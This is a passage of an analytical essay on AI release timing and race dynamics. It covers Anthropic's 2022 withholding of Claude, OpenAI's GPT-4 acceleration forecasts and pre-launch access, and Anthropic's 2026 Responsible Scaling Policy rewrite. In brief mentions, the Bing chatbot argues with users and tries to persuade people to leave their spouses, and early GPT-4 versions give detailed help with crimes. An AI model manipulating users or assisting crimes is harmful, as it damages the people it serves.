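Even if Anthropic did gain three months, Amodei gave a reason in September 2026 to think they were worth little. He wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023 because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) with those models felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Claude of 2022 was even simpler. Anthropic did use it for safety research while it was unreleased, but could have continued that research after a launch, though with fewer chips and people to spare.

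Gan's race model estimates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard of catastrophe to be worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a company in a race accepts the delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3% a month. Under a rule that bound every company, a cut of about 0.25%, 33 times smaller, would justify the same delay. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing company requires a cut of only 1.7%, about seven times what the common rule would require. In both cases, delay is worthwhile only if there is a hazard to reduce. Anthropic did not think that the systems of early 2023 posed an imminent danger, so a month's delay in 2022 could hardly have made that month much safer.

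Amodei's dismissal of the 2023 pause proposals does not necessarily contradict his pride in withholding Claude in 2022. The proposals would have paused work on models in order to study them, while Anthropic was trying not to start a race. If starting the race three months later also delayed everything after it by three months, the benefit would come in 2026 or later, when researchers have models worth studying, even though nobody had a good use for the time in 2022.

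The money that arrived after ChatGPT paid for chips and data centres, which take a long time to build, so a later boom would have meant a later build-out. But research continued regardless of the publicity. GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT appeared, and a boom that began with a stronger model might have attracted money even faster. Companies would therefore have made up some of the delay. Nobody has measured how much, and it is difficult to see how anyone could.

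Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A three-month delay would be between an eighth and a quarter of that. If half the delay had disappeared by 2026, about six weeks would remain, which is a small gain but would come when Amodei thinks extra time is most useful.

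If the boom had come later and the companies had kept working in the meantime, society would also have had less time to prepare for the models that followed. Most people learned what language models could do from ChatGPT, and governments became much more attentive to them afterwards. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems came out in March 2023, less than four months after the launch. Amodei also argues in his essay that slowing down gives people time to deliberate about how to use AI. They could not have used the autumn of 2022 for that, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew there was something to discuss.

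## OpenAI's wait before GPT-4 and its forecasts of acceleration

While ChatGPT was becoming famous, OpenAI already had a stronger model, GPT-4. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it under that name on March 14, 2023. Before the launch, OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of releasing the model would affect the pace of AI development. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months and did not explain why.

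### What OpenAI wrote about acceleration

OpenAI described the exercise in section 2.12 of the GPT-4 system card. It first raises a general concern about how systems like GPT-4 could affect AI research elsewhere. In a footnote, it quotes its 2018 Charter, in which it had raised concerns about a race in the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. OpenAI pledged in the Charter that if another careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. GPT-4 was far from AGI, so the Charter gave little guidance on when to launch it.

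OpenAI then defines acceleration risk as the risk of lower safety standards, bad norms and the earlier arrival of advanced AI. Only the last of these is about speed. A company can work against falling standards and bad norms by taking visible care over a launch, even if no rival slows down. So when OpenAI calls acceleration risk one of the reasons it spent six months on safety work, it could mean that it wanted to launch later or that it wanted to set a better example.

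The six-month figure is also approximate. An early version of the document said eight months, as quoted on *GPT 4*, a web page that collects facts about the model. August to March is eight calendar months if both are counted. The launch came seven months after mid-August, and a six-month wait would put the start in mid-September. OpenAI did not explain the change, though it noted that some safety work had begun even earlier, on unfinished versions of the model.

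For the forecasts, OpenAI looked for people with good track records in forecasting competitions, which score predictions against what happens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits employees Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with "acceleration forecasting", so they presumably ran the exercise. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had joined the policy team after writing a blog post that predicted the next few years of AI unusually well. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which later modelled Anthropic's delays of November 2026.

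The forecasters predicted how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. OpenAI reports that several changes would reduce acceleration but names only two, a further delay of six months and quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. It reports no result for commercialisation.

OpenAI qualified the finding about publicity, saying it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet launch may do little to limit acceleration when a capability is new and easy to use. It was almost certainly referring to ChatGPT.

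A separate study looked at GPT-4's effects on international stability. Besides the expected rise in foreign demand for competitors' products, OpenAI listed factors that can speed up AI development: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how passed between scientists, and existing export control agreements. Governments use export controls to slow other countries down, but a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to develop its own. OpenAI did not say how much any of these factors mattered, or connect them to a decision about the launch.

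Shoker probably worked on this study too. She led OpenAI's geopolitics team, according to Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, and the technical report credits her alone with testing GPT-4 for national security and weapons proliferation. The company returned to the subject in February 2026 with a paper based on interviews with former US defence secretaries and national security advisers, among others. Laird's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes that paper as being about how AI in general could change the balance of power, a much broader question than what one launch would do.

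### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published the direction of the effect its forecasters predicted but not its size. It did not release the questions, the indicators, the probabilities or the number of forecasters. The prediction that a delay "would reduce acceleration" is true whether a six-month delay holds rivals back by a week or by four months. Nobody can judge whether the delay was worthwhile without knowing how large an effect the forecasters expected.

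OpenAI did not date the forecasts either. Any forecasters who answered before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, had not yet seen a chatbot become a sensation. Any who answered in January 2023 already knew about Google's "code red" and might have expected another launch to add less acceleration. OpenAI presents the lesson about quiet publicity separately from the forecasts, which hints that the forecasts came first, but this is a guess from the wording.

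The most important omission is why OpenAI rejected the delay. OpenAI gave a reason to doubt that quiet publicity would work, but its only explanation for not delaying is a general statement, elsewhere in the system card, that the launch balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Waiting until September 2023 would have postponed the good uses and the learning. OpenAI may also have thought that most of the benefit of waiting came in the first few months, or it may not have wanted to give up the revenue.

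In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". This made GPT-4 harder to copy, which probably slowed some rivals a little, but a company that cared only about its market position would have done the same.

Competitors could also learn a good deal from the report. OpenAI had accurately predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from small models trained with a thousandth or less of the computing power. Rivals had learned from GPT-3 that larger models were predictably better, and this was more evidence that a company could roughly predict what an expensive training run would produce.

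### How to forecast the effect of a delay

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. To estimate the effect of delaying a launch, an organiser asks for two forecasts of the same event, one assuming the earlier launch date and one assuming the later, and compares them.

Here is an invented example. Suppose OpenAI asked in January 2023 how likely it was that a rival would release a model matching GPT-4 on a given set of tests by December 31 of that year. Two forecasters answer:

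| Invented forecaster | If GPT-4 launches in March | If GPT-4 launches in September | Implied effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 45% | 15 points less likely |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | None |

Ana thinks the delay would hold rivals back, and Ben thinks they would be working as fast as they could anyway.

Suppose OpenAI launches in March and a rival matches GPT-4 by December. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ana and Ben both score (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Their September forecasts can't be scored, because GPT-4 did not launch in September. They disagreed only about the effect of waiting, so we can't tell from the result who was right.

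In principle, OpenAI could test these forecasts by choosing launch dates at random for many models. If Ana's numbers were right, it would need about 170 launches in March and 170 in September to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No company will ever run that experiment, so the main reason to trust such a forecast is the forecaster's record on other questions.

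A conditional forecast can also mislead if forecasters infer something else from the condition. If Ana is told to imagine a launch in September, she might assume that OpenAI delayed because it had found a dangerous flaw in GPT-4. Rivals building similar models would probably run into the same flaw, so she would lower her estimate even if she thought the launch date had no effect on them. An organiser can reduce this problem by specifying the reason for the delay, or by asking forecasters to imagine that OpenAI picked the date by tossing a coin.

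Even a good answer about December 31 does not show how much time the delay gained, because rivals would have more than nine months to respond to a launch in mid-March but only three and a half to respond to one in mid-September. The organiser needs to ask about several dates. If Ana thought the chance after a September launch would reach 60% at the end of February 2024, she would be predicting that the six-month delay gained two months.

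Forecasters also have to choose what to predict. A rival's launch date is easy to check, but OpenAI's definition also includes lower safety standards and worse norms, which are much harder to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on a similar problem. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records) to produce 75 questions whose answers should be informative about the risks of AI. OpenAI's "concrete indicators" presumably served the same purpose, but outsiders don't know what they were, so they can't tell how closely the indicators tracked what OpenAI was worried about.

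It is also unclear how well a good general forecasting record carries over to AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a tournament that ended in October 2022 gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. That date already looks late. Predicting how a few companies will react within a year may be easier, but few forecasters in 2022 would have had much practice at it.

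### Who could use GPT-4 before the launch

OpenAI kept GPT-4 off the open market for seven months, but a growing number of outsiders used it during that time.

| Date | What happened | Who could use GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finished training and began recruiting outside experts to test the model | OpenAI's staff, then the experts |
| By October 2022 | OpenAI gave some customers a preview | Also a few companies, including Waymark |
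| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model | No change |
| About February 7, 2023 | Microsoft put an early version into its new Bing search engine | Also people in the Bing preview |
| March 10, 2023 | OpenAI tested the launch version | No change |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI launched GPT-4 | Also paying ChatGPT subscribers, and developers from a waiting list |

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that impressed a paying customer. Nathan Labenz, who worked at the video company Waymark, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2023 that his company got access through the customer preview because OpenAI valued its feedback. He found the model "leaps and bounds" better than anything the public had seen, and joined the outsiders looking for its weaknesses.

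Microsoft's use of GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with the idea of a long wait. On the day of the launch, the company revealed that anyone who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model. GeekWire noted that people had largely assumed this, though Microsoft had not confirmed it until then. Members of the public were therefore using a form of GPT-4 more than a month before OpenAI finished testing its own version. The Bing chatbot argued with users and, according to Fortune (2023), tried to persuade people to leave their spouses.

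Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing also weakens the case that OpenAI was trying to avoid provoking competitors. Microsoft didn't disclose which model it was using, but it openly promoted a search engine with a chatbot, which directly challenged Google. By February, delaying GPT-4 another six months would have kept it from the public only if Microsoft had also removed it from Bing.

### Safety work or a deliberate delay

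A company that delays a model for safety reasons should launch it when the safety work is done, whatever its rivals are doing, while a company that delays to avoid a race should be willing to hold back a finished model. OpenAI tested the launch version of GPT-4 on March 10 and released it four days later, and there is no sign that it ever held the model back after finishing it.

Some of the work was also needed to make GPT-4 usable. Before tuning, users had to write careful prompts for the model "to even know that it should answer the questions", according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*. The tuned version used in the early tests still gave detailed help with some crimes, but the launch version refused to. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

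OpenAI was evidently still developing GPT-4 during the months it describes as safety work, and some improvements made the product better as well as safer. OpenAI's work raised accuracy from about 30% to about 60% on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The final model could also handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions that the Alignment Research Center, an outside safety group, had tested for dangerous abilities. The Center did not test the final version before launch.

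The optional wait was therefore at most about five months, from October, when Waymark had a usable version, to March. It was probably shorter, because OpenAI expected a severe shortage of computing capacity at the launch and might not have been able to serve many customers in the autumn. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's staff had been planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023. The March 14 release fits that plan, so any extra delay because of concerns about acceleration was probably short.

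Whatever the motive, the wait could have slowed competitors. If OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 at the start of October, and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, the boom would have begun two months earlier. Like the estimate for Claude, this one assumes that the company was ready to launch, which it may not have been. The two months cannot be added to any delay from Anthropic's wait, because either company could have started the boom, so any delay required both to hold back.

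After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, holding back GPT-4 could delay only what competitors learned from GPT-4 itself. They were already hurrying, but they had no public measure of how far ahead OpenAI was. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while the best outside language model tested in a similar way had scored 70.7%. Competitors learned this 15 weeks later than if OpenAI had launched GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT, though anyone who correctly guessed that Bing was running GPT-4 had a good idea of OpenAI's lead about five weeks before GPT-4's release.

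OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it could use GPT-4 internally before the public launch. It reported "great impact on functions like support, sales, content moderation, and programming". It also used the model to help people judge AI outputs and to build filters for harmful content. The company does not say when this internal use began.

The larger problem with OpenAI's policy is that the company analysed the wrong launch. Its published forecasts concern GPT-4, but ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on an older, weaker model, had the biggest effect on the field. OpenAI has not mentioned making a similar forecast for ChatGPT, and a two-week deadline would have left little time for one.

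### The case for gradual release

OpenAI thought that waiting to release models could be risky. In February 2023, a few weeks before the GPT-4 launch, it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which argues that people should meet increasingly powerful systems one step at a time, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that this approach is attractive because researchers and governments can prepare better for problems such as unemployment and misinformation when they have actual AIs to think about.

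The development of GPT-4 gives this argument some support. OpenAI trained the model to make fewer factual errors partly by using answers that ChatGPT users had reported as false, and it collected difficult prompts from users of its products. A few dozen experts could not have supplied the same variety. ChatGPT sped up the competition but also helped make the next model safer, so it is hard to call its launch simply a mistake.

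Another argument against delay is that it can create an overhang. If a developer withholds one model while building a better one, the public may face both improvements at once, whereas smaller steps give schools, employers and regulators more chances to adjust. The strength of this argument depends on whether the developer also delays the next model. If OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for another six months while training its successor at full speed, the two launches would have been closer together. Postponing the successor by six months as well would have kept the gap the same.

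A similar worry is that chipmakers keep improving their products while a developer pauses, so the next training run may use more computing power and produce a bigger jump. This applies mainly to a delay in training, which OpenAI was not proposing. Delaying only the release of GPT-4 would not have left OpenAI's chips idle.

Waiting also deprives people of something useful. Labenz worried about where OpenAI was heading but still wanted existing AI to spread quickly. He pointed to a study in which a version of GPT-4 that could read images did better than human respondents on difficult medical cases, and he thought patients should have access immediately. He thought the danger came from racing to build systems that outperform people at everything, when methods for controlling such systems were nowhere near ready. A policy along these lines would release current models quickly but take more time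 over training the next ones, which is roughly the reverse of what OpenAI did in late 2022.

### Replies to OpenAI's argument

Gradual release gives society time to adapt only if it doesn't make later models arrive sooner. ChatGPT let people start adapting earlier, but by speeding up competition it may also have left them less time before later models arrived. Nobody knows which effect was larger. Waiting to release a model can slow rivals but also leave the public less prepared, and OpenAI's forecasters were asked only about the effect on rivals.

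A developer can also learn a lot from a model's use without releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that worked on tasks for long periods and failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, its term for releasing systems and improving safety as it learns from their use. But OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use, so the case is much better evidence for trying models out before relying on them than for selling them early.

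A release also may not show the public what a model can do. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 announcement that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and became clear only on harder tasks. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch* argues that people without a scientific background might not notice GPT-5's improvement, and that a disappointing launch could leave policymakers with a false sense of security. If so, society may fail to adapt even when companies release each model promptly. Published test results might inform governments better than a chatbot does, though ChatGPT got far more attention than any such results.

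OpenAI's argument also assumes that progress is fairly smooth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained that the company used to imagine AGI as a sudden break but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the newer view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This works less well if the next system has abilities the current one lacks. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card warned developers to plan for "capability jumps" after release, because new ways of tuning or prompting a model can make it more capable.

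The same 2025 post describes OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an earlier language model, as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, Fortune (2025) reported. The dispute matters for GPT-4 because a company can be cautious while releasing a model gradually. It can start with a few testers, then admit some customers, and open the model to everyone only when it is satisfied. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-4, until Microsoft released an early version to the public.

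Learning from mistakes is a reasonable policy when the mistakes are survivable, as when a chatbot insults users. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do irreparable harm before anyone learns from the mistake. The essay on GPT-5 recommends continuing with iterative deployment for now, but it also acknowledges that the strategy may suit more dangerous models less well.

OpenAI accepted part of this in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead it to change its approach to deployment. To act on that, the company would need a way to tell when a launch was too likely to speed up its rivals. The forecasts for GPT-4 were an early attempt, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it was working on more reliable ones, but it does not appear to have published any since. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025,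 OpenAI (2025) reported that its tests had found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models, but a model could pass such tests and still push competitors to move faster.

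## How Anthropic went from following the frontier to leading it

OpenAI's GPT-4 was stronger than both the first Claude, which Anthropic began selling in March 2023, and Claude 2, which came out that summer. Some investors and AI safety researchers thought this was deliberate and believed Anthropic had promised not to push the public frontier. In March 2024 the company launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than GPT-4. Two years later it rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models.

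### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

Neither side in the later dispute has produced a written promise from Anthropic to stay behind other companies. The sentence critics quote most is from *Core views on AI safety*, which says "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" and gives this as Anthropic's reason for generally not publishing capabilities research. The remarks about Claude that follow describe a decision Anthropic had already made and don't set a rule for later models.

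Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic wrote that it must "make every effort" to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies through research meant to improve safety, but it also refused to be so cautious that the most careful researchers only ever worked on systems far behind the frontier. The passage does not rule out releasing the best model, though a reader could easily conclude from it that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without advancing it. The essay's firmest plan was to commit to developing models above a certain level of capability only if Anthropic could meet safety standards.

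Amodei was a little more definite in interviews. He told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, he said that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the previous winter's acceleration, and that it had done a lot to stay on the frontier afterwards.

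The strongest claims come from private conversations. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalled discussing Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Branwen understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, catching up only after someone else had released a better model. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, also talked to Amodei and took this to be a commitment. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, had the same impression.

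Branwen's account is also relevant to the 2022 decision, because the conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT came out. If the account is accurate, Amodei was worried about races before there was an obvious one. However, Branwen didn't describe the conversation publicly until about 17 months later, after Claude 3 launched.

Anthropic staff gave mixed accounts of the company's position on pushing the frontier. Several outsiders said that employees, whom they did not name, had told them the company would not do so. One employee wrote that they had never had that impression, even before joining. As they understood it, the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees reportedly said at a social event that holding back might have been the company's practice for a while, but was never its policy.

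Potential investors seem to have heard something different again. A leaked pitch deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen thought this was compatible with letting competitors release first. A company could keep its best model private, sell its second-best, and release the improvements it had held back whenever a newcomer threatened it. Newcomers would then give up, much as few companies try to compete with Intel and AMD in processors. Other commenters doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell the best product.

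Branwen and Moskovitz are very different people, and both had spoken to Amodei, so he probably said something close to what they remember. It is less clear that he meant it to bind the company whatever happened. The chatbot boom had not started in October 2022, and a plan to avoid starting one would not necessarily apply once it had begun.

### Claude 3 against a year-old GPT-4

Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, in three sizes, of which Opus was the largest. The company said Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. It also promised frequent updates over the following months, because it did not believe model intelligence was anywhere near its limits.

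The size of the improvement depended on the test. On the multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Opus scored 86.8%, barely more than GPT-4's 86.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus scored about 50% and GPT-4 about 36%. But Anthropic's main comparison used the GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI had released an improved version that November, which still did better than Opus in some published results.

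Claude 3 came out 19 months after OpenAI finished training the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had presumably built better models since. So Anthropic may have moved the public frontier slightly while remaining behind the best unreleased models.

Whether Anthropic broke its own rule by releasing Claude 3 depends on what the rule was. In *Core views on AI safety*, the test was how far Claude was ahead of the best public model, and Claude 3 roughly passed it. If the rule was to release only second-best models, as Branwen and Moskovitz understood it, releasing Claude 3 broke it, assuming Anthropic's advertising was accurate. By Amodei's 2026 account, no rule applied any more, because the race had been going for 15 months by then.

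### The dispute over broken expectations

Critics said that either Claude 3 was no better than its competitors and Anthropic's advertising was misleading, or it was better and Anthropic had misled the people who thought it would not push the frontier. They took the promise of frequent updates as a sign that the company meant to keep trying to pass its rivals.

The critics also pointed out that Anthropic had gained from the belief. Engineers who worry about AI are more willing to join a company they think is not racing, and some donors and investors supported Anthropic for the same reason. The critics thought the company must have known what these people believed, and it had not corrected them.

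Some traced the change to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more powerful models. The policy limited Anthropic's pace based on the company's own safety measures, regardless of what its rivals had released. In hindsight, this meant that Anthropic could push the frontier as long as it did so safely. One critic had read the policy at the time as an extra limit on a company that would stay at or behind the frontier anyway, and argued that Anthropic should have announced such an important change plainly.

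Anthropic's defenders replied that people had mistaken a few soft remarks for a promise. They pointed out that the sentence about not wishing to advance capabilities is one aside in a long essay, and that people often do things they would rather not do. One defender suspected wishful thinking, since everyone was afraid of a race and hoped that at least one company would refuse to join it. Another argued that pitching aggressively to investors might have been useful if the money would otherwise have gone to more reckless developers. Critics answered that Anthropic would still have been telling investors one thing and its safety-minded supporters another.

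The defenders are right that *Core views on AI safety* alone gave readers little reason to expect a promise. Wishful thinking is a weaker explanation for the expectations of people who had asked Amodei directly. Even if he was only careless, he was talking to people deciding whether to support the company. Anthropic could easily have issued a short statement in 2023 that the situation had changed, and a critic was still asking for one more than a year after the launch of Claude 3.

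An unwritten rule also does little to slow a race, because rivals cannot rely on it and outsiders could not tell when Anthropic stopped following it.

### The case for having the best model

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need the largest models, because some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and because researchers have to see how their methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

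This is a good argument for building a frontier model, but a lab can build one without selling it, as Anthropic had shown with the unreleased Claude. The policy Branwen described would have kept this benefit, because the researchers would have worked on the best model while customers got the second best.

The argument for selling the best model is financial. Each new generation costs more to train than the last, so a company that earns too little will eventually have no frontier model for its researchers to study. In September 2026, Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly, which meant showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. Customers can easily switch between models, so the company with the best one gains a lot. But Anthropic sold weaker models than OpenAI's throughout 2023 and still attracted billions of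 dollars from Amazon and Google. It could afford to be slightly behind then, but might not have been able to as costs rose.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the safety practices of a successful company, an idea it calls a race to the top. But rivals who watch a leader closely enough to copy its safeguards will also notice how good its models are and hurry to match them.

These reasons answer the earlier case for waiting if the main danger was starting a race, since one had already begun. They answer it less well if the worry was the general pace of progress, as Anthropic suggested in 2023. Every company in a race can reason that its own next launch makes little difference, but the launches together still speed up progress.

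Amodei returned to this worry in the same September 2026 essay, when Anthropic was itself setting much of the pace of AI development. He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

### What the 2026 policy says about delaying alone

The Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 gave Anthropic a different reason to wait. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company repeated the commitment in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), promising "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

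On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

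An appendix lists the circumstances in which the company still makes commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
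| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their level of protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
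| None of these applies | No commitment to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count a model as highly capable if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept the overall rate of progress constant. AI could therefore be doing much of the research without triggering any of the commitments to delay.

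The commitment for a company in the lead resembles Anthropic's approach in 2022, but it is meant to contain a dangerous model, and it delays development as well as release.

The delay can also last only as long as Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model three months before anyone else and cannot show that it is safe. The commitment would hold the model back for about three months and then lapse, although the model would be no safer. If three months counts as "soon", the commitment would not apply at all. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant lead" in the appendix, and Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitment also requires clear evidence about rivals that, like Anthropic, keep unreleased models to themselves.

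The commitment to match careful competitors is closer to the public assurance that was missing in 2022, because Anthropic has now published its conditions. But the commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so a single reckless one would release Anthropic from it.

### The argument over the revision

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the old policy had worked. The policy had pushed the company to build better defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this had mostly not happened.

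One reason was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need later were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

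The fullest defence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. According to the essay, company leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The employee wrote that Anthropic could have met the requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. The employee thought that a pause on ambiguous evidence would look like a false alarm, and that some companies close behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity.

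The same employee argued that the old commitment made it harder to assess risks honestly. Anthropic might have to stop work if it concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. The employee had felt this pressure but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. This is a serious objection to strict promises by any company that judges its own models, and also an argument for having someone else judge them.

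Major news outlets described the change more bluntly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought The Wall Street Journal had oversimplified by attributing the change to competitive pressure, but he did not think it was wrong. He added that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting safety promises from any AI company.

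Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It changed the rule before it had to pause under it, and announced the change openly, which it had not done when it stopped waiting for competitors to release first. Still, a promise to pause matters most when competitors refuse to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected them to refuse. The employee who led the rewrite conceded that people had easily got the impression that the commitment was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

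Another objection to making restraint depend on rivals is that no company has to go first if each waits for proof that the others will be careful. Competitors also have little reason to slow down in response to a commitment that lapses when they speed up. The employee answered that no frontier company would pause for long on its own, so it was better to admit this than to keep a promise nobody would honour.

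In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for much stronger restraint, with AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international agreement is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. On this view, a pause can be useful even if rivals do not immediately join it, because it may change what they will agree to. Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to pausing for that purpose.

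In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) added to the policy that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. By July the policy's appendix stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of the listed situations applied. In November Anthropic suspended the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

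In his essay that month, Amodei called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He did not make this conditional on what competitors did. The July version of the policy contains no such promise.

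## Models withheld for other reasons and how soon rivals matched them

Developers have also withheld models for reasons that had little to do with a race. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. Google had the chatbot LaMDA by 2021 but did not turn it into a product until 2023, mainly to protect its reputation. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners because it was so good at breaking into software. If keeping a model off the market slows rivals, it should do so whatever the motive, so these cases help test the claims made about Claude and GPT-4. In all three cases, however, the developer announced its model publicly, whereas OpenAI heard about the first Claude through a rumour.

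### GPT-2 in four stages

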